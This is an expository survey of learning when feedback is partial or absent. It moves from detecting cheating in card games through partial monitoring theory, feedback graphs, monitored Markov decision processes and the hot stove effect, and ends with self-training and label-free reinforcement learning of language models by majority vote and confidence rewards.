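Metzner and Zwillinger (2020), in *Kuhn Poker with Cheating and Its Detection*, show how much a player can gain by considering the possibility of cheating. In their game, two players each get one of three cards, and the third stays face down. Each player puts in a dollar and can bet one more. In a fair game, the first player loses about 6 cents per hand on average.

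If the second player secretly looks at the third card, they know both hands. A first player who suspects nothing then loses 22 cents per hand. (Metzner and Zwillinger give 67 cents, but this seems to be a mistake, because the wins and losses they list for each deal add up to 22.) A first player who knows about the cheating can cut the loss to 11 cents by calling more often with the middle card, so that the cheat gains nothing by bluffing. A monte player can do better by not betting.

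### Poor tracking or a crooked dealer?

The 92% figure depends on the player knowing that they would win 60% of honest rounds, but many players don't know how good they are. Suppose a player still starts with a 10% suspicion of cheating, but thinks they are equally likely to be a good tracker, who wins 60% of honest rounds, or a poor one, who loses sight of the queen and wins a third of them by luck. After five losses, the probability of cheating is only 61%. There is a 36% chance that the table is honest and the player is a poor tracker, and a 3% chance that the table is honest and the player is a good tracker who has been unlucky.

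In this case, many more losses would point to cheating, because even someone guessing at an honest table wins a third of the time. But a player who consistently misreads an honest dealer's movements, for instance by always confusing the two cards in the dealer's right hand, could lose every round, just as they would at a crooked table. Losses would then have a likelihood ratio of 1 between these two explanations, so the player could never tell them apart by continuing to bet on the card they had followed.

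A player who sometimes wins still can't tell from the win rate alone, even over many rounds, whether the losses come from poor tracking or cheating. Someone who wins 30% of the time may be a poor tracker at an honest table, or may win 60% of fair rounds at a table where the dealer cheats in half of all rounds.

A player should stop betting whether they are tracking the card badly or being cheated, so they don't need to know which is true to make that decision. If a win pays as much as a loss costs, betting is profitable only when the chance of winning is above one half. The explanation matters more for what the player does next, such as practising or calling the police.

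### Betting at random

A player can test whether the dealer is cheating by ignoring the shuffle and rolling a die to pick a card. At an honest table, this wins one time in three on average, regardless of where the queen is or how well the player can follow it. The chance of losing ten times in a row is then (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. If a crooked dealer can make every bet lose, ten straight losses multiply the odds of cheating by about 58, which raises a 10% probability of cheating to 87%.

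A loss on a random pick is weaker evidence than a loss by a good tracker, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 2.5, but the player doesn't need to estimate their own skill to use it.

Testing a table with ten random $10 bets at even money costs an average of about $33 if the dealer is honest ($3.33 per bet) and $100 if the dealer is crooked. If crooked dealers never pay, the player can stop after the first win, which reduces the average cost at an honest table to about $10. Smaller bets would cost less, but a dealer might not bother to cheat for them.

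Random betting only detects dealers who can cheat after the player has picked a card. If a dealer relies on the throw alone, the queen is still under one of the three cards, and a random pick still wins a third of the time. A player who wins a third of their random bets but almost none of their bets on the card they followed can conclude that they are following the wrong card, although the cause could be their own mistake rather than the dealer's throw.

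They could then bet on one of the two cards they hadn't followed. If the card they followed was never the queen, they would win half the time, which at even stakes would only break even. A dealer who noticed the new strategy could exploit it.

Refused bets are also informative. Suppose the dealer refuses three out of ten random bets, and the cards later show that these were the only three that would have won. If the refusals had nothing to do with the cards, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. A player who ignored the refused bets would have only seven straight losses as evidence, which happens 5.9% of the time at an honest table.

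### When the dealer sweeps the cards away

Suppose the dealer sweeps the cards away before anyone can see them and settles the bets later, out of the player's sight. This may itself be a sign of cheating. If honest dealers did it in one round out of 20 and crooked dealers in half their rounds, each sweep would make the odds that the dealer is crooked ten times higher.

If every dealer did this in every round, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the player could learn nothing about the dealer or about their own tracking from any bet, random or otherwise. Theorists call this a hopeless game. A player who had already learned to follow the queen at honest tables could keep doing so, and would be right for as long as the dealer remained honest, but they couldn't find out if the dealer started cheating.

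A player can leave at any time and lose only the chance to learn more. The player who wins 60% of honest rounds and starts with a 10% suspicion of cheating gains 0.2 stakes on average in an honest round and loses a full stake in a crooked one. The expected winnings alone therefore justify another bet only while the probability of cheating is below one in six. A single loss raises that probability from 10% to 22%. But 40% of honest tables also begin with a loss, and a player who leaves after that loss will never learn that the dealer was honest.

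One more bet might be worth making for the information. If crooked dealers never pay, a win would prove the dealer honest, and the player could profit from later rounds. The table shows how many later rounds it would take to cover the expected cost of the extra bet, assuming the player leaves after losing it.

| Losses so far | Probability of cheating | Average result of one more bet, in stakes | Later rounds needed |
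|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 22% | −0.06 | 1 |
| 2 | 41% | −0.29 | 5 |
| 3 | 63% | −0.56 | 13 |
| 4 | 81% | −0.78 | 35 |
| 5 | 92% | −0.90 | 89 |

After one loss, the player should usually try again. After five losses, another bet makes sense only if the game is likely to last at least 89 more rounds, and a street game probably won't, because the dealer packs up when the police appear. If the player leaves then, there is still an 8% chance that the dealer was honest. A dealer who knew that the player reasoned this way could keep them playing by letting them win an early round.

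## What can be learned when only some actions reveal their result?

A monte player who walks away learns nothing more about the dealer. A bank that turns down a loan application likewise never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. In what researchers call the selective labels problem, the learner's own choices determine which outcomes it sees.

Suppose a bank lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those borrowers default. As with the doctor whose patients didn't all come back, the bank can tell only that the default rate would have been between 3% and 43% if it had lent to everyone. It can narrow this range by lending to some people it would normally refuse.

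Suppose a repaid loan earns a bank $100 and a default costs it $1,000, so lending is profitable only if fewer than one applicant in 11 defaults. The bank believes that 12% of one group would default, but the true rate is 5%. Because it refuses everyone in the group, it never sees evidence against its belief, and it gives up an average of $45 per applicant. Lending to 100 of them as a test would lose an average of $3,200 if the default rate were 12%, but earn an average of $4,500 if it were 5%. If exactly five of the 100 defaulted, that result would be about 18 times as likely under the 5% rate as under the 12% rate.

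### Partial monitoring and its four classes

The theory of partial monitoring deals with how much a learner must pay for information like this. A partial monitoring game consists of two tables, both of which the learner knows in advance. The loss matrix gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the feedback matrix gives the symbol that the learner sees. In each round, the learner picks an action and the world picks an outcome, but the learner sees only the symbol. For the bank, with losses in units of $100 compared with the better decision, the two matrices look like this:

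| Action | Loss if the applicant would repay | Loss if the applicant would default | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend | 0 | 10 | Whether the applicant repays |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 | Nothing |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) describes a game with the same structure, called apple tasting. An orchard owner can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and then can't sell it.

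Every game with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes, depending on how the best possible learner's worst-case regret grows with the number of rounds, T. The figures for a million rounds ignore constant factors and, for easy games, logarithmic factors as well.

| Class | Growth of regret | After a million rounds | When a game belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
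| Easy | √T | 1,000 | The learner can compare close rivals by using them |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | Comparing some close rivals requires a worse action |
| Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 | The learner can't compare some close rivals at all |

Two actions are close rivals here if they would tie for best at some mix of outcomes, with no other action between them. The bank's two actions tie when one applicant in 11 would default. Lending reveals whether the actual default rate is above or below that, so the game is easy.

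Antos and colleagues proved the classification for nearly all games with two outcomes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed it for all finite games. No finite game falls between the classes, so none has a best possible regret that grows like T^0.6. The gaps disappear when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, cite a proof that for every exponent from 1/2 to 1, some such game has a best possible regret that grows like T raised to that exponent, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of T.

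### What a label costs

The spam filter's game is hopeless when the filter can't read messages and gets no feedback on its guesses. Lattimore and Szepesvári add a third action, "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals the correct label. A wrong guess still incurs a loss of 1, and the class of the game now depends on c.

If c is 0, the filter can ask about every message and never lose anything, so the game is trivial.

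If c is 0.2, the best fixed action is "not spam" when less than 20% of the messages are spam, "spam" when more than 80% are, and "don't know" in between. The close calls are therefore always between a guess and asking, never between the two guesses. This makes the game easy, because the filter can settle a close call by asking, which adds little loss when the two actions are almost equally good.

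If c is 0.7, asking for a label is never the best action, because guessing the more common label gives an average loss of at most 0.5 per message. The hard choice is now between the two guesses, which are almost equally good when about half the messages are spam. Neither guess reveals anything, so the learner has to ask for labels to find out which is better. The game is hard because each request adds at least 0.2 more loss than the better guess, however close the two guesses are.

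In the borderline case, c = 1/2, asking ties with both guesses when exactly half the messages are spam and is otherwise worse than one of them. Earlier classifications called such actions degenerate and left out games that had them. Lattimore and Szepesvári showed that these actions can still provide useful information, and that this game is easy.

Antos and colleagues classify games with two outcomes by listing the actions that can be strictly best, ordered from the one that best suits the first outcome to the one that best suits the second. If the list has only one action, the game is trivial. If it has more, but no two neighbours are both silent, the game is easy. If two silent actions are neighbours, the game is hard when some other action reveals the outcome and hopeless when none does. When c is 0.2, "don't know" is between the two silent guesses. When c is 0.7, it is no longer on the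 list, so the two guesses become neighbours.

The general conditions have names. A game is globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference in loss between any two actions that might be best, using feedback from any of its actions. It is locally observable if the learner can compare close rivals using only those two actions and others that tie with them. In symbols, comparing actions a and b requires a score v for each action and symbol such that, for every outcome i,

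Σ v(c, Φ(c, i)) = L(a, i) − L(b, i)

where the sum runs over all actions c, L is the loss matrix and Φ the feedback matrix. To compare "spam" with "not spam", the filter can score −1 when it asks and the message is spam, +1 when it asks and the message is legitimate, and 0 when it guesses. If it asks about one message in 50, chosen at random, it multiplies the scores by 50, and their average is then correct in the long run.

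### Where the two rates come from

Suppose one of the bank's two actions is better by a small amount Δ per applicant. Finding out which takes about 1/Δ² loans. Each of these loans costs at most Δ more than refusing, so the whole test costs at most about 1/Δ. Never finding out would cost at most ΔT over T applicants. The bank's regret is roughly the smaller of these two amounts. It is largest when they are equal, which happens when Δ is 1/√T and makes the regret about √T.

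The spam filter can't save money on close calls in this way if labels are expensive. Suppose c is 1, and the filter asks about m messages at the start, then uses whichever guess would have done better on them. Asking adds at most m to its regret. From m random messages, it can estimate the difference between the two guesses' average losses to within about 1/√m. If it picks the wrong guess, the true difference is probably no larger than that, so the mistake costs about T/√m at most. The regret is therefore roughly

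m + T/√m

This is smallest when m is (T/2)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about 1.9 × T^(2/3). With a million messages, the filter should query about 6,300, for a regret of around 18,900. Querying only 1,000 would raise the regret to around 32,600, and querying about 100,000 would raise it to around 103,000. More sophisticated strategies can lower the constant but not the power of T.

Regret grows more slowly than the cost of a label because the filter requests fewer labels when they cost more. If each label cost 1,000 instead of 1, the filter should ask about only 63 messages, and its regret would be ten times as high.

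### Why optimism can fail

Many learning programs use a rule called optimism, which chooses the action that would be best if everything uncertain turned out as well as it plausibly could. This works for choosing restaurants, because a diner who tries an overrated restaurant finds out that it is overrated. It fails for the spam filter when c is 0.7. Asking isn't the best action under any assumption about the messages, so an optimistic filter never asks and never learns.

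Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, note that Thompson sampling, which chooses each action as often as it is likely to be best, also fails in some games. They recommend information-directed sampling, which chooses the mix of actions with the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / information gained

Suppose the filter expects a regret of 0.05 from its best guess and 0.2 from asking, and only asking provides information. The ratio is lowest if it asks about one in every three messages. Once it is surer of its guess and expects a regret of only 0.01 from it, it should ask about roughly 5% of them. Kirschner and colleagues proved that, when the unknown facts about the world stay fixed, this one method achieves nearly the best possible rate in every class of game with finitely many actions.

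### Using information about each case

Real banks know something about each applicant, and spam filters can read messages, so a learner can use what it finds out about one case to judge similar ones. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, developed fast methods for this setting. They assume that the hypotheses the learner considers include the correct account of how outcomes depend on the visible information.

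The method for hard games usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise picks one at random. The method for easy games is less likely to choose an action the larger its estimated disadvantage. With two actions, it chooses the one that looks worse with probability 1/(2 + κ × disadvantage), where κ sets how quickly the probability falls. If κ is 100, it chooses an action that seems worse by 0.1 about 8% of the time, and one that seems worse by 0.5 about 2% of the time. Both methods achieve the best possible rates.

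They tested the second method on a service that answers questions with a cheap language model or an expensive one. If the service gives the cheap model's answer, it never learns whether the answer was right. If it pays for the expensive model, it can compare the two answers. Paying for the expensive model therefore corresponds to the bank's decision to lend.

The test used 12,648 yes-or-no questions and counted the expensive model's answer as correct. At every wrong-answer penalty tested, the new method had a lower average total cost than an older method with a similar guarantee. A simple strategy of exploring first and then committing was also competitive, although its guarantee is worse. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest there were too few questions for the difference in guarantees to show. They also tuned every method using its final total cost, which a real service couldn't do in advance.

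### Feedback graphs

An action sometimes reveals how other actions would have done. If a shop sells a lamp for $20, the owner knows that the customer would also have bought it for $15. Researchers draw this as a feedback graph, in which each action is a point and an arrow from one action to another means that choosing the first reveals the loss of the second. An action that reveals its own loss has an arrow to itself. The graph has every possible arrow under full feedback, and only the arrows from each action to itself under bandit feedback.

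*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs Without the Graphs* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2016) describes three classes of graph, which match the easy, hard and hopeless games. In the first, every action either reveals its own loss or has its loss revealed by all the others, and regret grows like √T. In the second, some actions don't meet that condition, but every action's loss is still revealed by at least one action, and regret grows like T^(2/3). In the third, at least one action has a loss that no action reveals, so the learner can't keep its regret low.

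When every action reveals its own loss, regret over T rounds grows like √(αT), where α is the size of the largest set of actions that reveal nothing about each other. If 100 actions are split into five groups, and choosing any action reveals the losses of its whole group, α is 5. With bandit feedback, where each action reveals only its own loss, α is 100 and regret is about 4.5 times higher.

These results assume that the learner sees the graph, at least after each round. The lamp seller doesn't, because the full graph depends on the highest price the customer would have paid. Cohen and colleagues found that hiding the graph can make an easy problem impossible. In their example, action A always has a loss of 1/2, and action B has a loss of either 0 or 1. In one world, B's loss is 1 in 3/8 of the rounds, so B is the better action, and in the other it is 1 in 5/8 of them.

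In both worlds, whichever action the learner chooses, it sees B cost 0 in 3/8 of the rounds and 1 in another 3/8, and sees nothing about B in the remaining quarter. B's unseen costs are all 0 in the first world and all 1 in the second. The data are missing not at random, and the learner can't tell which way they are biased. The wrong action costs an extra 1/8 per round in each world, so any strategy has an average regret of at least T/16 in one of them.

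Seeing the graph after each choice would let the learner tell the two worlds apart. In every round, at least one of the two actions reveals B's cost, and in a quarter of the rounds only A does. In those rounds, B's cost is always 0 in the first world and always 1 in the second. A learner that chose A could use the graph to recognize these rounds, and would need only one to identify its world.

Hiding the graph hurts the learner much less if the arrows are unrelated to the losses. Cohen and colleagues proved that the learner can then still achieve a regret of about √(αT) when the losses are random draws from a fixed distribution. *Efficient Contextual Bandits with Uninformed Feedback Graphs* (2024) reports a similar rate for learners that also see information about each round, not counting the error from fitting their prediction models.

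Even this kind of independence may not be enough if the learner can't recognise a missing observation. Russo, Song and Pacchiano (2025), in *Pure Exploration with Feedback Graphs*, studied a learner that sees a 0 whenever an arrow fails. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the learner can't find the best action, however much data it has. An action that shows a 1 in 30% of rounds may give a reward of 1 30% of the time and always be visible, or give a reward of 1 60% of the time and be visible in half the rounds. Zhao's language learner had the same trouble separating how often a meaning comes up from how often speakers choose a particular form for it. If rewards can take any value in a continuous range, the problem disappears, because an observation of exactly 0 almost certainly means the arrow failed.

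### When an agent sometimes sees no reward

So far, each choice has affected only the current round. A robot's choices also affect where it is and what it can do next. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent earns rewards as its actions move it between states with fixed probabilities. A monitored Markov decision process adds a monitor that shows the agent either its true reward or nothing. (A monitor that shows false rewards poses a different problem.) For example, if a supervisor goes home, the robot stops seeing rewards, but its task stays the same.

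*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how optimism fails here. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin far away. It can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes at first that both coins are very valuable, so it goes to the nearer one without pressing the button. It sees no reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it keeps collecting the small coin forever.

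They keep exploration separate from estimates of reward. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, then divides the logarithm of the total number of steps by the count for the least-tried action. If the result is above a threshold, the agent goes to try that action. Otherwise it does what seems best. With a threshold of 1, it would aim to try each action in each state about 7 times in the first 1,000 steps and 14 times in the first million, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. The agent learns how to reach a little-tried action from whether it got there, which it can always observe.

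Parisi and colleagues proved that this agent eventually learns the best behaviour if every reward is visible under some circumstances. They tested it in four small environments with several kinds of monitor. Some monitors hid rewards at random, while others penalised the agent for each look or required a sequence of actions before revealing rewards. Their agent was the only one of six that found the best behaviour in the great majority of runs with every monitor. Optimism worked very well when rewards were always visible and nothing happened by chance, but it often failed when the monitor hid half of the nonzero rewards at random.

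### What to assume about rewards that stay hidden

Some rewards may never be visible, however much the agent explores. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, imagine an agent with three choices. One leads to a snake and another to gold bars. The third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. They argue that the agent should consider every world that would look the same to it and choose the behaviour that does best in the worst of them. In the worst world here, the third choice leads to a snake, so the agent should take the gold.

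An agent that assumes the worst too soon will miss rewards it could have seen with more effort. One algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some, it looks for rewards it has never seen. In the rest, it tries to earn as much as possible, assuming that rewards it has never seen are as bad as they could be.

The agent decides where to look by treating each failed attempt to see a reward as evidence that the chance of seeing it is low. After n failures, the highest chance the agent still considers plausible is 1 − e^(−β/n), where a larger β makes it slower to give up. If β is 3, which corresponds to about 95% confidence, this upper limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100.

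Kazemipour and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many steps the agent takes before it behaves nearly as well as possible by this worst-case standard. The limit grows in proportion to 1/ρ, where ρ is the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If that chance is 5% instead of 50%, the limit is ten times higher. They also showed, in a simpler setting, that no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

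On 48 benchmark tasks, the new algorithm clearly beat Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 and matched it on the other five. In one environment, the rewards on some squares were never visible. The older agent kept visiting those squares because it had started with random guesses about their value and nothing corrected those guesses, while the new one learned to stay away. However, this test favored a pessimistic learner, because the hidden rewards were as bad as the rules allowed. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would also eventually learn to avoid such squares if it started with pessimistic guesses.

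Milgrom's sceptical buyer also assumes the worst, but only because a seller's silence is evidence of bad news. A broken sensor is no more likely to hide bad rewards than good ones, so a missing reading isn't evidence that the reward was bad. The agent assumes the worst to limit its losses.

An agent can also guess that hidden rewards resemble visible ones. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) simulated a robot that gains a point for watering a dry plant and loses one for watering a wet plant. They first let the robot choose at each step whether to see its reward, and it lost 0.2 points each time it did. A robot that treated unseen rewards as 0 chose to see them all the time, because watering seemed worthless otherwise. A second robot, which ignored steps with unseen rewards, chose to see its reward whenever it watered. A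 third used the rewards it had seen to train a neural network to predict the others, and it soon stopped choosing to see them.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. In theory this problem is unsolvable, because the robot can't rule out that watering is harmful on the right. The robot with the neural network still watered plants properly in both halves. But when the researchers put cacti in the right half, the robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants, because it never saw the one-point penalty for watering a cactus there.

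The reporting rule explains the difference. In the first room, whether the robot could see a reward depended only on the plant's location, and plants needed the same care everywhere. In the second, the hidden half contained a kind of plant that the robot had never seen watered. A bank takes the same risk when it judges refused applicants by the record of those it accepted, especially if its loan officers turned people down for reasons that don't appear in the data.

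To make the robot more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 neural networks on the same visible rewards. The networks' predictions agreed for familiar plants but could differ for new ones. The robot then planned for the more pessimistic predictions in random groups of ten networks. It watered ordinary plants slightly more often than before, but cut its watering of one unfamiliar kind by about 80%. This method is less drastic than always assuming the worst, because the robot is cautious only where its experience leaves it uncertain. Its caution would still be a mistake if the new plants needed water.

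### The hot stove effect

People face the same problem when they avoid something after a bad experience. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either.

Suppose a diner's usual restaurant always serves meals worth 5 out of 10. At a new restaurant, each meal is equally likely to be worth 3 or 9, for an average of 6. The diner keeps going to the new restaurant until the average of the meals there falls below 5, then never returns. Half of diners leave after one meal, and about 62% leave eventually, even though the new restaurant is better. If its meals were worth 1 or 7 instead, for an average of 4, some diners would overrate it at first, but they would keep going back until they discovered the mistake, and all of them would eventually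 leave. Diners who underrate a restaurant don't discover their mistake, because they stop eating there.

This can make a learner look averse to risk even if it doesn't mind risk. If the new restaurant's meals were worth 3 or 7, its average would equal the usual restaurant's. Yet three-quarters of diners would give up on it by the ninth meal, and all of them would eventually. Denrell and March argue that learning from experience is biased in this way against risky and unfamiliar options.

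They also found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. If the diner eats five meals at the better new restaurant before judging it, the chance of eventually leaving falls from 62% to 34%. As with the spam filter, gathering more information has a drawback, because the diner also has to eat five meals at every bad restaurant.

Selective feedback doesn't always lead people to worse decisions. In *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007), people who learned the outcome only for the cases they accepted went on to make decisions no worse than those of people who always learned it. One possible reason is that a learner loses less information by rejecting a single case than by giving up on an option altogether. A loan officer who wrongly refuses one applicant can still learn from similar applicants who get a loan, but a diner who gives up on a restaurant has no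 other source of information about it.

Elwin and colleagues also found that people seemed to fill in missing outcomes from what they knew about the task, rather than remember only the outcomes they had seen. For instance, they might assume that a rejected case would have turned out badly. This could badly distort a loan officer's estimate of the default rate. Suppose that 5% of the 600 accepted applicants default and that 20% of the 400 refused applicants would have. The true default rate across all 1,000 is 11%. An officer who forgets the refused applicants would estimate 5%, and one who remembers them all as defaulters would estimate 43%. The second officer would also become more confident with every refusal, because each one would seem to confirm that the bank was right to be strict.

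## Can a learner improve with no outside feedback at all?

Unlike the overconfident loan officer, some learners improve without any outside feedback. Their gains are easier to judge if we know how much outside feedback helps, which statisticians have calculated exactly for a card-guessing game.

Experiments on extrasensory perception often use a deck of 25 cards, with five copies of each of five symbols. A subject guesses each card in turn. In a 1981 paper, Diaconis and Graham compared the best guessing strategies under different kinds of feedback. With no feedback, the best strategy averages 5 correct guesses. It averages 6.63 if the subject hears "right" or "wrong" after each guess, and 8.65 if the subject sees each card after guessing it.

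Without feedback, no strategy can raise the expected score above 5. In a well-shuffled deck of 25 cards, with five of each symbol, each position is equally likely to hold any card, so any guess has a one-in-five chance of being right. The expected score is the sum of these chances, 25 × 1/5. Strategy affects only how much the score varies. A subject who says "star" 25 times always scores exactly 5, while one who names each symbol five times will sometimes score much higher or lower.

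Feedback helps because cards are not returned to the deck. A subject who sees each card can keep count and guess the symbol with the most copies left. Hearing only "right" or "wrong" is much less useful when there are many kinds of card, because a wrong guess rules out just one kind.

| Deck | No feedback | Hears "right" or "wrong" | Sees each card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cards, five each of five symbols | 5 | 6.63 | 8.65 |
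| 52 different cards | 1 | 1.72 | 4.54 |

With 52 different cards and yes-or-no feedback, the best strategy is to name one card until it turns up, then do the same with another, and so on. Diaconis, Graham and colleagues (2020) proved in *Card Guessing with Partial Feedback* that if the number of copies of each card is fixed, the yes-or-no score never exceeds a fixed limit, however many kinds of card are added. The score of a subject who sees every card keeps growing as more kinds are added.

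### When the shuffle is imperfect

The proof that nobody can beat chance assumes a thorough shuffle. *No FEEDBACK?* (Krityakierne and Thanatipanonda, 2022) studies what a player can do without feedback when the dealer takes a pack in a known order, cuts it into two piles and riffles them together only once or a few times.

After one riffle, about half of the first 20 cards come from the pile that was on top. If the 20th card also comes from that pile, it is probably close to number 10 or 11 in the original order. The best strategy is to guess 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and so on for the top half of the pack, and mirror this in the bottom half. For 52 cards, this averages about 7.2 hits, more than the 4.54 a player can expect from seeing every card in a well-shuffled pack.

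The player has to be right about the original order. If the pack started in reverse order, the same guesses would average about 0.56 hits, fewer than the 1 hit expected from a well-shuffled pack. Without feedback, the player would never discover the mistake.

The card player gains from an assumption about how the world works. A learner can also improve by working out what it already implicitly knows. A student who checks a long multiplication by a second method may find an error without being told anything new. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mathematical question with a single answer already determines that answer, so the learner lacks the ability to extract it. Bayes' rule doesn't describe this kind of improvement, because it assumes the learner has already worked out everything its beliefs imply.

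Checking has limits too. If the student misread a digit in the question, both methods will give the same wrong answer.

### Self-training

In self-training, a learner starts with a few labelled examples, uses them to label many others, and then retrains on its own labels. Self-training usually relies on each class forming a separate cluster, with few examples in between.

Suppose a program has to tell two species of bird apart by weight. The 120 birds of the lighter species are spread evenly between 8 and 12 grams, and the 120 of the heavier species between 16 and 22. A biologist has identified one bird of each species, weighing 12 and 22 grams. The program draws a line halfway between them, at 17 grams, which puts about 20 of the heavier birds on the wrong side. It then averages the weights on each side of the line, getting 10.9 and 19.5 grams. Moving the line halfway between these averages,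 to 15.2 grams, puts every bird on the correct side.

The same method can make a good rule worse. Suppose the birds' weights are spread evenly from 8 to 22 grams with no gap, and the species changes at 12 grams. If the biologist has identified birds of 9 and 14 grams, the first line, at 11.5 grams, misclassifies fewer than 4% of the birds. Retraining moves the line to 13.25 grams, then to about 14.1, and eventually to 15, where it misclassifies 21%, because each round treats the previous round's mistakes as correct labels. The 14-gram bird is now on the wrong side, so the program could detect the problem by checking its rule against the biologist's labels, but not by checking it against its own.

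### Learning what a signal means

A learner may also receive outside signals without knowing what they mean. For example, a smart speaker might hear its owner react to each answer with personal expressions of pleasure or annoyance. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, proved that a learner can work out which reactions mean success, and act on them, under three assumptions:

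- The reactions contain information about whether the action succeeded.
- Once it is settled whether the action succeeded, the reaction doesn't depend on the action or the situation. The owner uses the same expressions for a good song and a good weather forecast.
- Actions chosen at random usually fail.

The learner searches for a way of acting together with a way of scoring reactions from 0 to 1. It looks for the pair that gives the largest difference between its average score and the average score of random actions. Under the second assumption, this difference equals

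(success rate − random success rate) × (average score after success − average score after failure)

With ten possible actions and one right answer, random actions succeed 10% of the time. A learner's value is its success rate minus that 10%, multiplied by 1 if it scores reactions correctly or −1 if it reverses them. A learner that always succeeds and scores reactions correctly gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One that always fails and scores annoyance as pleasure gets (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The correct reading gives the larger value, so the learner can identify it. With only two actions, both products are 0.5, so the learner can't tell pleasure from annoyance.

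Xie and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. The learner guessed which digit each picture showed, then saw a handwritten 1 if it was right and a handwritten 0 if it was wrong, without knowing what these meant. After 60,000 examples, it classified 82.2% of new digits correctly. A learner given the same feedback in plain form, as "right" or "wrong", reached 85.6%, and one given the correct digit each time reached 90.6%. The 3.4-point gap between the first two learners was smaller than the variation between runs.

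The learner could have solved this task by sorting the reactions into two clusters, but Xie and colleagues constructed ten tasks where clustering fails. In the first, a picture of a 0 means success and any other digit means failure. In the second, a 1 means success, and so on. When the learner acts at random, each digit makes up a tenth of the reactions in all ten tasks, so the learner can't tell from the reactions alone which task it is facing. It has to look at how the reactions change with its actions.

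### Rewarding the majority answer

A smart speaker at least gets a reaction, but several recent experiments have trained language models without any outside signal about their answers. They adapt a common form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and a checker rewards the correct ones. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

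*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the checker with a vote. The model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer served as the label. Solutions that reached this answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The model trained on the test questions themselves but never saw the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after training, for two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and one set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

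| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

A model trained on its own votes can end up better than its original votes. On another set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's solutions scored on average more than 20 points higher after training than its majority answers had at the start. The researchers took new votes throughout training, so the labels improved along with the model.

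Voting worked even when the majority was often wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's vote initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the majority's wrong answer and correctly earned a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and think it helps explain their results.

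A high share of correct rewards can be misleading, however. Suppose 10 of the 64 solutions reach the same wrong answer, 4 reach the right one, and the other 50 all reach different wrong answers. Then 78% of the rewards are correct, but training makes the most common wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely. If the model gets better at this question, it must be because of what it learned from other questions.

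Sampling more solutions doesn't necessarily make a majority vote more accurate. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. The wrong answer wins about two-thirds of the time in votes among 64 solutions, and almost every time in votes among 6,400. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish random variation in a vote from bias in the model's majority. Sampling more solutions reduces the random variation, but a model generally can't detect the bias without outside supervision. They therefore tried only to limit the damage from random variation, by changing the model less when a vote looked unreliable. Their method matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

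*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang et al., 2026) presents a method meant to stop a wrong majority from reinforcing itself. The method accepts a majority answer only if the agreement is strong. It also learns from answers that are probably wrong, identified partly by the model's uncertainty when it produced them. This should help when votes are scattered, but if a model consistently makes the same mistake, the wrong answer will still pass the agreement test.

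### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence as its reward, in a method they call Intuitor. At each step of a solution, a language model assigns a probability p to each of the V tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next. The measure of confidence for that step is

−(1/V) × Σ ln(V × p)

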